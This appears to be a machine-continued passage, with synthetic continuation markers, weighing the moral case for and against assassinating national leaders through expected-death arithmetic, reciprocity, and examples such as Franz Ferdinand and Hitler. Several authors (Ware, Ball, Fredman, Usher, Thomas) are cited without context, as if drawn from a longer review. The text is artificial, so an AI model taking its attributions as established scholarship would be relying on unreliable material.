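The moral case for killing a leader is that it may spare people who are far less responsible for a war than he is. Suppose killing a ruler has a 10% chance of preventing a war that would kill 10,000 people. Killing him would save an expected 1,000 lives, mostly those of conscripts and civilians who never chose to fight. On this view, it is wrong for a law to put the ruler's safety ahead of his subjects'.

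The case against such killings starts from reciprocity. If each one made other governments readier to copy it, and this added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk that each of the world's 190 or so national leaders would be killed, about four more leaders would die over twenty years. Four deaths are far fewer than a thousand, so reciprocity would hardly matter if only leaders' lives were at stake. But if one in twenty of those killings started a war as deadly as the one prevented, the expected death toll would be about 1,900.

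The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often killing a leader stops a war and how often it starts one. The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 set off the First World War, but the historian Simon Ball, whose book Ware reviewed, blames the scale of that disaster on Austria-Hungary, which used the murder as a reason to attack Serbia without proof that Serbia had ordered it. Ball finds it harder to identify recent assassinations of lasting importance. Fredman also doubts the benefits, writing that if somebody had killed Hitler in 1938, another Nazi might have taken over and behaved no differently.

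Fear of assassination could also cause wars before any leader is killed. Usher warns that a leader who thinks he is on a list of targets will strike first instead of waiting to find out. Hobbes said the same of frightened people with no government above them, and states are in roughly that position.

Abandoning the rule would endanger some leaders more than others. A dictator who already lives in a bunker would lose little, whereas a prime minister who meets voters in the street would have to stop or accept the danger. Thomas (2001) predicted in *Another tool against terror* that if the United States dropped its ban, somebody would eventually retaliate. American presidents have the best protection of any elected leaders, so they may be willing to take that risk. Their cabinet members, their former aides and the leaders of allied countries would face the same risk with much less protection.
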